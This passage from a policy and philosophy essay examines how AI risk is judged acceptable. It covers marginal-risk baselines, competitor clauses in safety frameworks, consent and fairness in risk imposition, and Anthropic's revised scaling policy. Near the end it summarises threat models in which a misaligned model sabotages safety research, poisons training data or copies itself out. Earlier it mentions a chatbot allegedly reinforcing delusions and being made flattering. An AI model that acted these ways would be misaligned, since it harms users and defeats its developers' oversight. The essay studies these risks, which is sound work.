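A baseline that moves with each release can permit a large increase in total risk. If every release may add 5 per cent to the risk of the one before, the risk after ten releases is 1.05 to the power of 10, or 63 per cent higher than at the start. After 35 releases it is about five and a half times as high. A limit set 5 per cent above a fixed starting point would cap the total at that level, however many releases followed. GAMAB also prevents this increase, because it requires every system to be at least as safe as the last.

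A developer could also avoid the limit by taking smaller steps. A model that added 8 per cent to the risk would break a 5 per cent rule, but two successive models that added 4 per cent each would pass. The ten models need not all come from one company. Five competitors could release two each, always using the latest rival model as the baseline.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) examines this problem in developers' safety policies. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can appear to add only a little risk while the total becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers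 name their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that comparing new models with existing ones could let overall risk grow exponentially. It particularly opposes judging a developer's next open model against its previous one. Open weights make this growth in risk hard to reverse, because published weights remain part of everyone else's baseline.

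The 63 per cent is what the rule would permit, not a forecast. If banks get better at detecting fraud, the total risk of fraud may fall even as models improve. But somebody has to measure the total to find out, and a developer that reports only the latest increase has not. Diffuse harm is especially easy to miss this way, because each release may change people's habits too little for anyone to detect.

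### When a rival is less careful

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

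OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, had the most conditions. Under it, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework containing this clause as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the framework.

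Anthropic's clause grew broader. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with the government. By 2025 it could loosen them if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate, but the clause did not require it to stay safer than the rival.

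Google DeepMind's clause concerned security against theft. The company might protect a model less strictly if publicly available models with weaker security had about the same abilities. Meta built the comparison into its definition of critical risk, which covers a model only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means that once two companies' models can each enable the same catastrophe, neither meets the definition. Microsoft considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search.

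Anthropic has since reorganised its policy around the problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the trust that helps to oversee the company must both approve the risk report.

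Some of the new commitments use comparisons with rivals to raise standards. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when competitive pressure would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so.

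### Does a rival's recklessness excuse one's own?

The best argument for these clauses is that a developer that holds back alone may change very little. If a fraudster can quickly get the same help from another company's model, a strict filter protects few potential victims and blocks some honest users. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

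The argument that a rival's unsafe model makes a company's safeguards redundant works only for some harms. Williams and colleagues explain that it applies to criminal misuse only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by using both models together. A famous chatbot may attract criminals who would never have found a more dangerous but obscure one. The argument mostly fails for accidents. If one company's chatbot responds badly to suicidal teenagers, removing another company's safeguards would still expose more people to harm.

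For loss of control, the marginal risk of a new system depends on how dangerous rива systems already are. If three rivals' systems each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a fourth such system adds almost one percentage point. But if each of the three carries a 50 per cent chance, the total is already 87.5 per cent, and an equally dangerous fourth system adds only 6.25 points. A developer could therefore take a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and report a much smaller marginal risk because its competitors were so reckless.

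In most other industries, a company could not defend the risks it creates by pointing to a competitor's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They note a partial exception in biology, where one more laboratory handling a virus that others already study may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

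Other people's conduct can sometimes change what is safest. On a motorway where everyone is speeding, someone driving at half their speed may cause a crash. But the presence of other drunk drivers does not excuse driving drunk. Competitor clauses are easier to defend when a company can show that relaxing a safeguard would prevent harm than when it can show only that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If a company admits that the industry's total risk is unacceptable, that total remains unacceptable to the people exposed to it, however small the company's share.

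Developers also find it hard to apply the clauses accurately. They need to know what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, but companies keep some safeguards secret, and Anthropic was unsure whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. Developers also have an incentive to conclude that the rival is less careful, because doing so saves them money and time. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies also count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the least careful developer still determines that limit.

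Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who develops mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working in five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully claim that protecting the worker at their mine would have made no difference, because the other four exposed him to more than enough asbestos. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all the owners liable.

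## Must the people exposed to a risk agree to it?

A regulator can weigh benefits, set a limit or compare two systems without asking anyone who would be at risk. Häggström gives an example in which not asking would plainly be wrong. A taxi is carrying a passenger and two members of his family towards a canal bridge that has begun to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks for permission, and the passenger refuses. Häggström was writing in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. He thought that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives the decision might endanger.

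If the driver had jumped without asking, the passengers would have had a serious complaint even if nobody was hurt. That complaint is hard to explain without also condemning every careful driver in the city.

### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

Most people think they have a right not to be killed or injured by others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low the probability of such harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates that right. The strictest answer is that imposing any risk, however small, violates it. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that this would forbid people to drive in any town where somebody else lives. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid that result.

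The first way to limit the right is to apply it only to risks above a certain probability. Nozick doubted that a believer in rights could defend such a threshold, because stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and a minimum probability is hard to justify in a tradition that sets no minimum for harms. Hansson accepts that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but he finds nothing in the idea of a right that determines where the limit should be. A limit for each person also ignores how many people are at risk. If an AI release gave each of 8 billion people a 1-in-2-million chance of death, each person's risk would be below a threshold of 1 in a million, but the expected number of deaths would be 4,000.

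The second is to let people infringe the right if they pay compensation. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1-in-a-million risk of death calls for $10 in compensation, so a developer that imposed this risk on all 8 billion people would owe $80 billion. The developer could instead pay only the people it hurts. This would work for fraud, but people who die can't be compensated, and after an extinction there would be no one left to pay.

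In *Imposing Risks* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson considered a case in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She held that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. Critics reply that these claims cannot both be true, since turning on the stove was how she caused the death. If Thomson is right, a developer could be justified in releasing a system and still have caused a harm that it ought not to have caused. That would help explain why the developer owes the victim something even if it took every reasonable care.

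A right against risk therefore needs exceptions, and the most natural exception is for people who have agreed to the risk.

### What users agree to

In medicine, consent is valid if the patient is capable of deciding, has adequate information and chooses freely. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, add that patients agree to a specific procedure with known risks, performed by identifiable people within a set time. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service agrees to something much vaguer. The user may be 15, having a psychotic episode, or required by an employer to use the system. The developer may also change the model a month later, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o more flattering.

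Pistilli and Trevelin are mainly concerned with people whose data developers use for training. In their example, a voice actor agrees to let a company use recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could imitate the actor making political endorsements or giving financial advice, and the actor could not have assessed all these uses beforehand. Users have a similar problem. A man who signs up for help with his tax return has not considered that he might spend six months discussing a delusion with the same system. He can at least stop using it, whereas removing the influence of the actor's recordings from a trained model is very difficult.

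Technology companies have relied on broad terms to claim consent before. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. Researchers showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative posts, to see whether this changed the mood of the users' own posts. When critics objected, the researchers replied that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. This is a poor defence, because people who do not know about an experiment cannot decide whether to take part in it.

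Millar and Heppner want companies that test risky AI in public to follow three rules adapted from medical research. Companies should tell people that they are part of a test, keep existing safeguards working, and report harm more fully. The second rule would have applied to Uber, which had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system in an experimental self-driving car. The car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018.

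The employee behind the wheel of Uber's self-driving test car had at least accepted the job. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian the car killed, was crossing a road, and nothing Uber told its staff or customers could have counted as her agreement. A user's consent covers, at most, the risks to that user. It doesn't cover the risks to a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written letter, or to Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her.

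### A veto for everyone

Requiring informed consent from everyone exposed to a risk would give each person a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a patient with no medical training can refuse some interventions against the advice of many expert physicians. This is workable in hospitals because one patient's refusal does not stop the next patient's operation. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medical practice typically involves one patient at a time. A developer cannot release a model to the world and also shield the neighbours of its users from the risk, so one person's refusal would block the release for everyone.

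If everyone affected had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. Hansson points out that one person could forbid a neighbour to drive, and the neighbour could forbid that person to heat a house with coal, leading to "a society of stalemates". Giving people less than a veto would avoid the stalemate, but Häggström cites Hansson's later view that this should not be called informed consent, because people could no longer opt out.

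Hansson has other objections to borrowing the medical standard. Nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, and people asked for consent are shown a finished plan that they should have helped to draw up. The second objection seems especially important for AI. By the time a model is ready for release, the developer has chosen its training data and safeguards and decided how much money the model needs to earn back. A yes-or-no question at that stage leaves out most of what a worried person might want to change. Hansson does think that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees, whom it can identify and ask.

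### Consent that people would have given

Surgeons sometimes operate on an unconscious patient because she would agree if she could. Perhaps a developer could likewise argue that reasonable people would accept the risks of its system if they thought about them properly.

Philosophers have used hypothetical agreement of this sort to choose rules for a whole society. John Rawls imagined people choosing a social order without knowing what position each will have in it, or how likely any position is. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed that each person has an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the social order with the highest expected welfare.

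The two versions can give different results for an AI system. A chatbot's medical advice might prevent 40 deaths a year and cause 10. Harsanyi's choosers would approve the chatbot because it lowers their chance of dying. Rawls's rule gives no clear answer, because the worst position is an early death whether or not the company releases the chatbot. Rawls intended the rule for the basic institutions of society, not for single products.

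Hansson objects that people facing uncertainty follow different decision rules, and nobody has shown that they would agree on which risks to allow. If they agree only because they all follow the same rule, the rule settles the question and their agreement adds nothing. Harsanyi's version, for instance, leads back to expected-value reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that real people do know who they are, so uncertainty about their place in society gives them little information about the risks they actually face.

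Hypothetical consent is also too convenient for whoever imagines it. A surgeon who presumes an unconscious patient's consent cannot ask her, and usually gains little from guessing wrong. A developer that presumes the public's consent expects to profit from doing so, even though it could ask the public.

### Elections and opinion polls

Häggström agrees that giving each individual a veto would have stopped much of the technological progress that made societies rich, but he does not think this entitles AI companies to go ahead without asking anyone. He wants the population to consent collectively, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw no sign of either. His argument rests only partly on the danger of extinction, because he expects even successful AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

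Collective consent works best when the people at risk live in one place and already have a government. Swedish law normally lets a municipality veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on its territory, and in 2020 the council of Östhammar voted to accept one. Residents who opposed the repository could not individually veto it, but they could campaign against it and vote against the councillors who approved it. The people exposed to risk from a general-purpose AI system live under many governments, and even a perfect American election on whether to deploy one would represent only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

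No country has held a referendum on whether to release an AI model, so the nearest evidence comes from opinion polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents had to choose between two policies in many of the questions.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
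| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The ban in these questions would last only until research had proved more powerful systems safe. Most respondents preferred it to no regulation, but most also preferred safety standards to the ban. They would accept some risk, but they did not want to leave the decision to the companies. In a separate question, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Support was nearly the same among Democrats and Republicans. Age made more difference, with only half of voters under 35 preferring required to voluntary review.

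The institute designed the questions and ran the survey itself, with volunteers from online panels. It reports that YouGov, a polling company it paid to repeat some of the questions in 2023, got similar results. The forced choices are better evidence than the agree-or-disagree questions, because each option came with its strongest objection. A "guaranteed off switch" had 86 per cent support, but few people would oppose one, and the institute asked about it without stating what it would cost or how it would work.

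The survey also asked whether people were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks. Overall, 56 per cent were more concerned and 18 per cent were more excited. The split was 61 to 14 among Democrats and 52 to 23 among Republicans. But a worried person may still accept a risk, so these figures are weaker evidence about consent than respondents' choices between policies.

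But polls can't authorise a release. Respondents give their opinion in a few seconds, usually without knowing anything about a particular model, and nobody has to act on what they say. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with safeguards. Even an informed majority could not give away the rights of the minority. A survey of likely American voters also leaves out children and foreigners, who would bear the same risks.

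Polls are more useful as evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given. A developer that builds smarter-than-human AI before it can show that the system is under its control can hardly claim the American public's support. Evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion, including the Australian survey in which half of respondents rejected even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits.

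### Justifying a risk to each person

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, a policy is acceptable if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, whether or not anyone has actually agreed to it. To judge a policy, one compares the strongest objection that any individual has to it with the strongest that any individual has to the alternative. Small objections from many people do not add up, so a million mild headaches cannot outweigh one death.

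Requiring agreement works well when everyone knows who will be hurt, but becomes difficult when they know only the odds. Suppose an AI service gives each of a million users a benefit worth $100 a year, but will also kill one of them each year, and nobody can predict whom. If a life is valued at $10 million, the 1-in-a-million risk costs each user $10 a year.

If we judge the service ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, every user has a net gain of $90 and nobody has a reason to object. But one user dies so that the others can have a service worth $100, and this counts against the service if we judge it ex post, by what happens to each person. Her objection is far stronger than that of any single user who would have to do without the service, and since the users' objections do not add up, the service is wrong on this view.

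The ex post view rules out too much. If users' risks were independent, the chance that nobody died in the first year would be 37 per cent. With 10 million users, it would be about 1 in 22,000. Any popular activity with a small risk of death is almost certain to kill someone, so a strict ex post view would rule out road traffic and air travel along with the AI service.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view. In one of his cases, a million children will die of a virus unless they get one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each child with a damaged leg. The second would give each child a 1-in-1,000 chance of death and otherwise leave them unharmed. For a single child, a doctor could reasonably choose the second. Frick argues that if this choice is justifiable to each child alone, making it for a million children wrongs none of them,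 although about 1,000 will die.

A defender of the ex post view can deny that a choice that is right for one child must be right for a million. A doctor choosing for one child can reasonably hope that nobody will die, while a doctor choosing for a million knows that some children will die who would otherwise have lived with a limp. Frick's argument still seems persuasive where everyone faces the same odds, since it would be strange to refuse each child the better prospect because other children were getting it too.

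Lotteries pose a harder problem for the ex ante view. Imagine a scheme that picks a few citizens at random for lethal medical experiments whose discoveries lengthen everyone else's life. Each citizen's prospects might improve, but the scheme would be monstrous. Frick responds that a policy has to be justifiable at every stage. Once someone has been selected, the experimenters cannot justify to him what they are about to do. The vaccine has no comparable second stage, because nobody has to do anything further to the unlucky children.

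After an AI service is released, its developer can often learn which users are at risk. At release, a suicidal teenager may be one of a million users with the same apparent risk. If the developer's monitoring later flags her conversations, she is an identified person in serious danger, and the developer must be able to justify to her what it does next. It cannot justify leaving the system unchanged by citing users' average prospects at launch.

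Users also face unequal risks from the start. Suppose 1,000 of the million users are prone to delusions, and the one death each year will be among them. Each of them faces a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, which costs $10,000 at the same value of life, in return for a $100 service. The release is no longer justifiable to them, even ex ante, unless the developer finds a way to protect them. A developer could make everyone's odds look equal by not researching who is vulnerable, so the test has to use what a reasonable investigation would have found.

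In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to information about people's identity. If doctors learned which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to save, the view would forbid that vaccine, although the same number would die. Suikkanen proposes a version of the ex post view that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. Both the victim's death and how small her risk had been would then matter, though somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

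*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the policy was justifiable to the victim beforehand, she seems to have no complaint left when it harms her. Yet if an AI service killed her, most people would think the developer owes her family something, particularly if it earned money from the service.

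The ex ante view also gives surprisingly little protection to people who get no benefit from a system. Suppose the service kills one of a million non-users each year. Each non-user can object to a risk worth $10, but each user would lose $100 if the service closed. Because the view compares individuals one at a time, it appears to favor the users. It also can't distinguish a service that is certain to kill one random person in a million from one with a 1-in-a-million chance of killing all of them, because each person's prospects are the same. It therefore gives no reason to think extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths.

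### A fair system of risks

Hansson tries to protect people who gain nothing from a risky activity without giving them a veto over it. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable if the benefit outweighs it, because the benefit may go to somebody else. Requiring that the person at risk receive the greater benefit would fix that, but it would also ban traffic, since a stranger's car journey is usually of no use to her. So Hansson allows reciprocal risks. Other people may endanger her by driving because she may endanger them in the same way, and the arrangement leaves everyone better off.

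This still covers only exchanges of the same risk. A woman may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while using products from another factory that pollutes someone else's air. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange different risks and benefits, as long as the whole system works to each person's advantage. But a society could meet that condition while one class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. To rule this out, he adds a requirement of fairness, so that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her.

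Under Hansson's rule, a developer must explain why it is acceptable to expose a particular pensioner to AI fraud, whereas a cost-benefit analyst can justify the risk by pointing to the total gain. The developer could say that she benefits from cheaper medicines and better public services that AI makes possible, even if she never uses a chatbot. That would be a good answer if she really received those benefits and people like her did not bear most of the losses, but not if the benefits were only forecasts or went mainly to shareholders and skilled workers.

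Whether a release meets Hansson's criterion depends largely on what counts as part of the system. If the system includes all modern technology, nearly any new product could pass, because almost everyone in a rich country is better off with that technology than without it. If it includes only chatbots, almost every chatbot would fail, because non-users get little or nothing from them. The most sensible comparison is probably between society with the release and society without it, including any safeguards and compensation that would come with each. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and says it must be made more specific before people can apply it.

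Because the criterion judges whole systems, it could at least take account of diffuse harm, which no single exchange between a user and a developer reveals. It is less helpful with extinction, because even if everyone shared the gains from AI equally, they might still disagree about whether a 2 per cent risk of dying was to their advantage. Aaronson might accept that risk, while many of the Australians in the survey would refuse one half as large.

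### Risk at someone else's discretion

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving taxis that Waymo was testing there. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) argues that the usual accounts of risk miss part of her complaint. Although the boy was unhurt and the probability of a crash may have been low, the family's safety depended on decisions they had no power to influence.

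Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not being under anyone else's unchecked power. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the idea, holds that someone with power over others dominates them when they have no control over how he uses it. He can then interfere at will and with impunity.

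The Chandler tests were dominating in this sense for three reasons. The companies had far more power than the residents. The residents depended on the companies for their safety and could avoid the cars only by staying off the streets or moving away. The companies' power was also largely unchecked. Self-driving car firms had moved tests from California to Arizona partly to escape stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents.

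Most of this applies to a general-purpose AI system. A user who distrusts a chatbot can easily switch to another, but a person harmed by somebody else's use of the system cannot avoid the harm by switching. A developer's good intentions do not help much, because a company may choose strong safeguards this year and weaken them next year because a rival has weaker ones, as several developers' policies allow. Like a slave with a kind master, the people who rely on those safeguards depend on someone else's goodwill.

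This account does not condemn all driving. Anyone with a car has the power to kill a pedestrian, but drivers do not act with impunity, because they face speed limits, licence tests and prison if they drive recklessly. Maheshwari and Nyholm also treat domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how reliable and accessible the protections are. By this measure, the lawsuits against OpenAI somewhat reduce its power over the public, but only after someone has been hurt, and a court could not hold anyone responsible for human extinction.

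The philosopher Niko Kolodny traces complaints of this kind to being made another person's inferior rather than to a loss of freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends the republican view against him. The Chandler family could object on either ground, and the remedy would be much the same. Someone accountable to the residents would need the power to set conditions on the tests and to stop them.

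This is more practical than requiring universal consent. People can be free of a developer's unchecked power without having a veto over every release, provided they can challenge its decisions through institutions able to overrule it. Maheshwari and Nyholm go further and say that a dominating imposition of risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. That seems too strong. If a company with no outside oversight had a vaccine that would stop a deadly epidemic, it would be hard to justify making the people it could save wait for a regulator. Accountability also does not make a risk small. If an elected government licensed a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the people who had voted against it would be in just as much danger as if the developer had decided alone.

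## What do AI developers treat as acceptable?

The company that builds a general-purpose AI system usually decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic published the first policy for such decisions in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. These policies are known as frontier safety frameworks, and most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has to satisfy a further test before going ahead. The wording of that test is the closest most companies come to defining acceptable risk.

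### Four written tests

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. It recommends a stricter test for the whole industry. For instance, a developer whose model could help people make weapons should offer a "strong argument" that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" or set a fixed standard for "strong".

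The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches a higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Another threshold applies when an organisation relies on AI systems so heavily that the systems could sabotage its work and make a later catastrophe much more likely.

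The remaining threshold is for automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if AI normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, it would have to improve 81-fold.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use different tests for acceptable risk. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the table describes the April 2025 version. For Meta, the table describes the company's first framework.

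| Developer | Test for a dangerous model | Harms covered | Do benefits count? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The benefits justify the risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Yes | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Not in the test itself | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
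| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A safety case shows that the risk is low enough | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Only in general terms | An internal governance body |
| Meta (February 2025) | The remaining risk is no more than moderate | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Senior managers |

OpenAI's framework blocks the release of a model with "high" capability in a listed area until its safeguards are good enough, and a model with "critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind holds back a model that reaches a critical capability level until the governance body accepts the safety case. Meta's framework keeps high-risk models inside the company and stops development of critical-risk ones. Anthropic has promised to delay only in two situations, both of which depend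 on what its rivals are doing.

None of these tests would have caught the harms alleged in the chatbot suicide lawsuits, because deaths that occur one at a time don't meet the frameworks' definitions of catastrophe. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies handle smaller harms through other policies, such as their rules for users. These policies don't usually include a test of whether the total harm is acceptable.

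Diffuse harm is mostly missing too. OpenAI tracked a danger only if, among other conditions, its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual decline in how carefully 100 million people check what they read would probably not qualify unless it became irreversible. Google DeepMind's category of harmful manipulation comes closest, since it concerns models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. But it is aimed at the misuse of persuasive models, and a population can lose a skill without anybody intending it.

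### Scores for the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. They also included whether the company had defined a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical tolerance.

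Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Even a company that adopted the best practice from any framework on each criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies had neither stated which capabilities would make them pause development nor searched systematically for risks they had not thought of.

The scoring reflects a particular view of what a framework should contain. Campos and Papadatos, who helped write it, had earlier proposed that developers start from a numerical risk tolerance and derive everything else from it. A company that agreed with Koessler and colleagues that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for this purpose would lose marks for honestly leaving one out. Unreliable estimates reasonably explain the lack of a precise number, but a company can still say roughly what it would refuse to do. "Sufficiently minimize" could mean a 1-in-a-million chance of catastrophe,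 or 1 in 100 if the company's leaders thought that sufficient.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Most readers took this to mean it would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, removing that wording but keeping its existing safeguards.

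Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

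Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

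Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

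Anthropic's old policy set strict safeguards that the company could relax if its rivals were careless. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would write an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. It removed that threshold and now only recommends a comparable argument, at a much higher level of automation.

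Williams and Freund worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal that the danger was real, because pausing would hurt the company, and it might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic will largely be judging its own progress toward goals it sets itself.

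They nevertheless came to a fairly positive view of the change. Honouring the promise would have let rivals overtake Anthropic. Keeping it but using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that each new model added little risk. Dropping it openly at least told the public what to expect. This is a persuasive defence of Anthropic's honesty, but the change weakens the position of the people exposed to the risk. Under the old wording, they could accuse the company of breaking its word if it released a model it considered too dangerous. Now the company can release such a model and still comply, provided it explains its decision and gets the required approvals.

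### Arguing that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated 14 August, is an example of such an explanation. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July, the most capable of which were Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Its longest argument is about misalignment, which roughly means that a model is pursuing something its developers or a reasonable outsider would object to.

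*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out the structure of this argument. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could help to cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in the training data of future models, or copying itself to computers outside the company. It argues separately that other routes add little risk (Claim 7) and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose (Claim 8). For the eight routes, it divides misalignment into kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

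risk = probability of the misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic fills in this formula with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
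| Unknown and present only in certain situations | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

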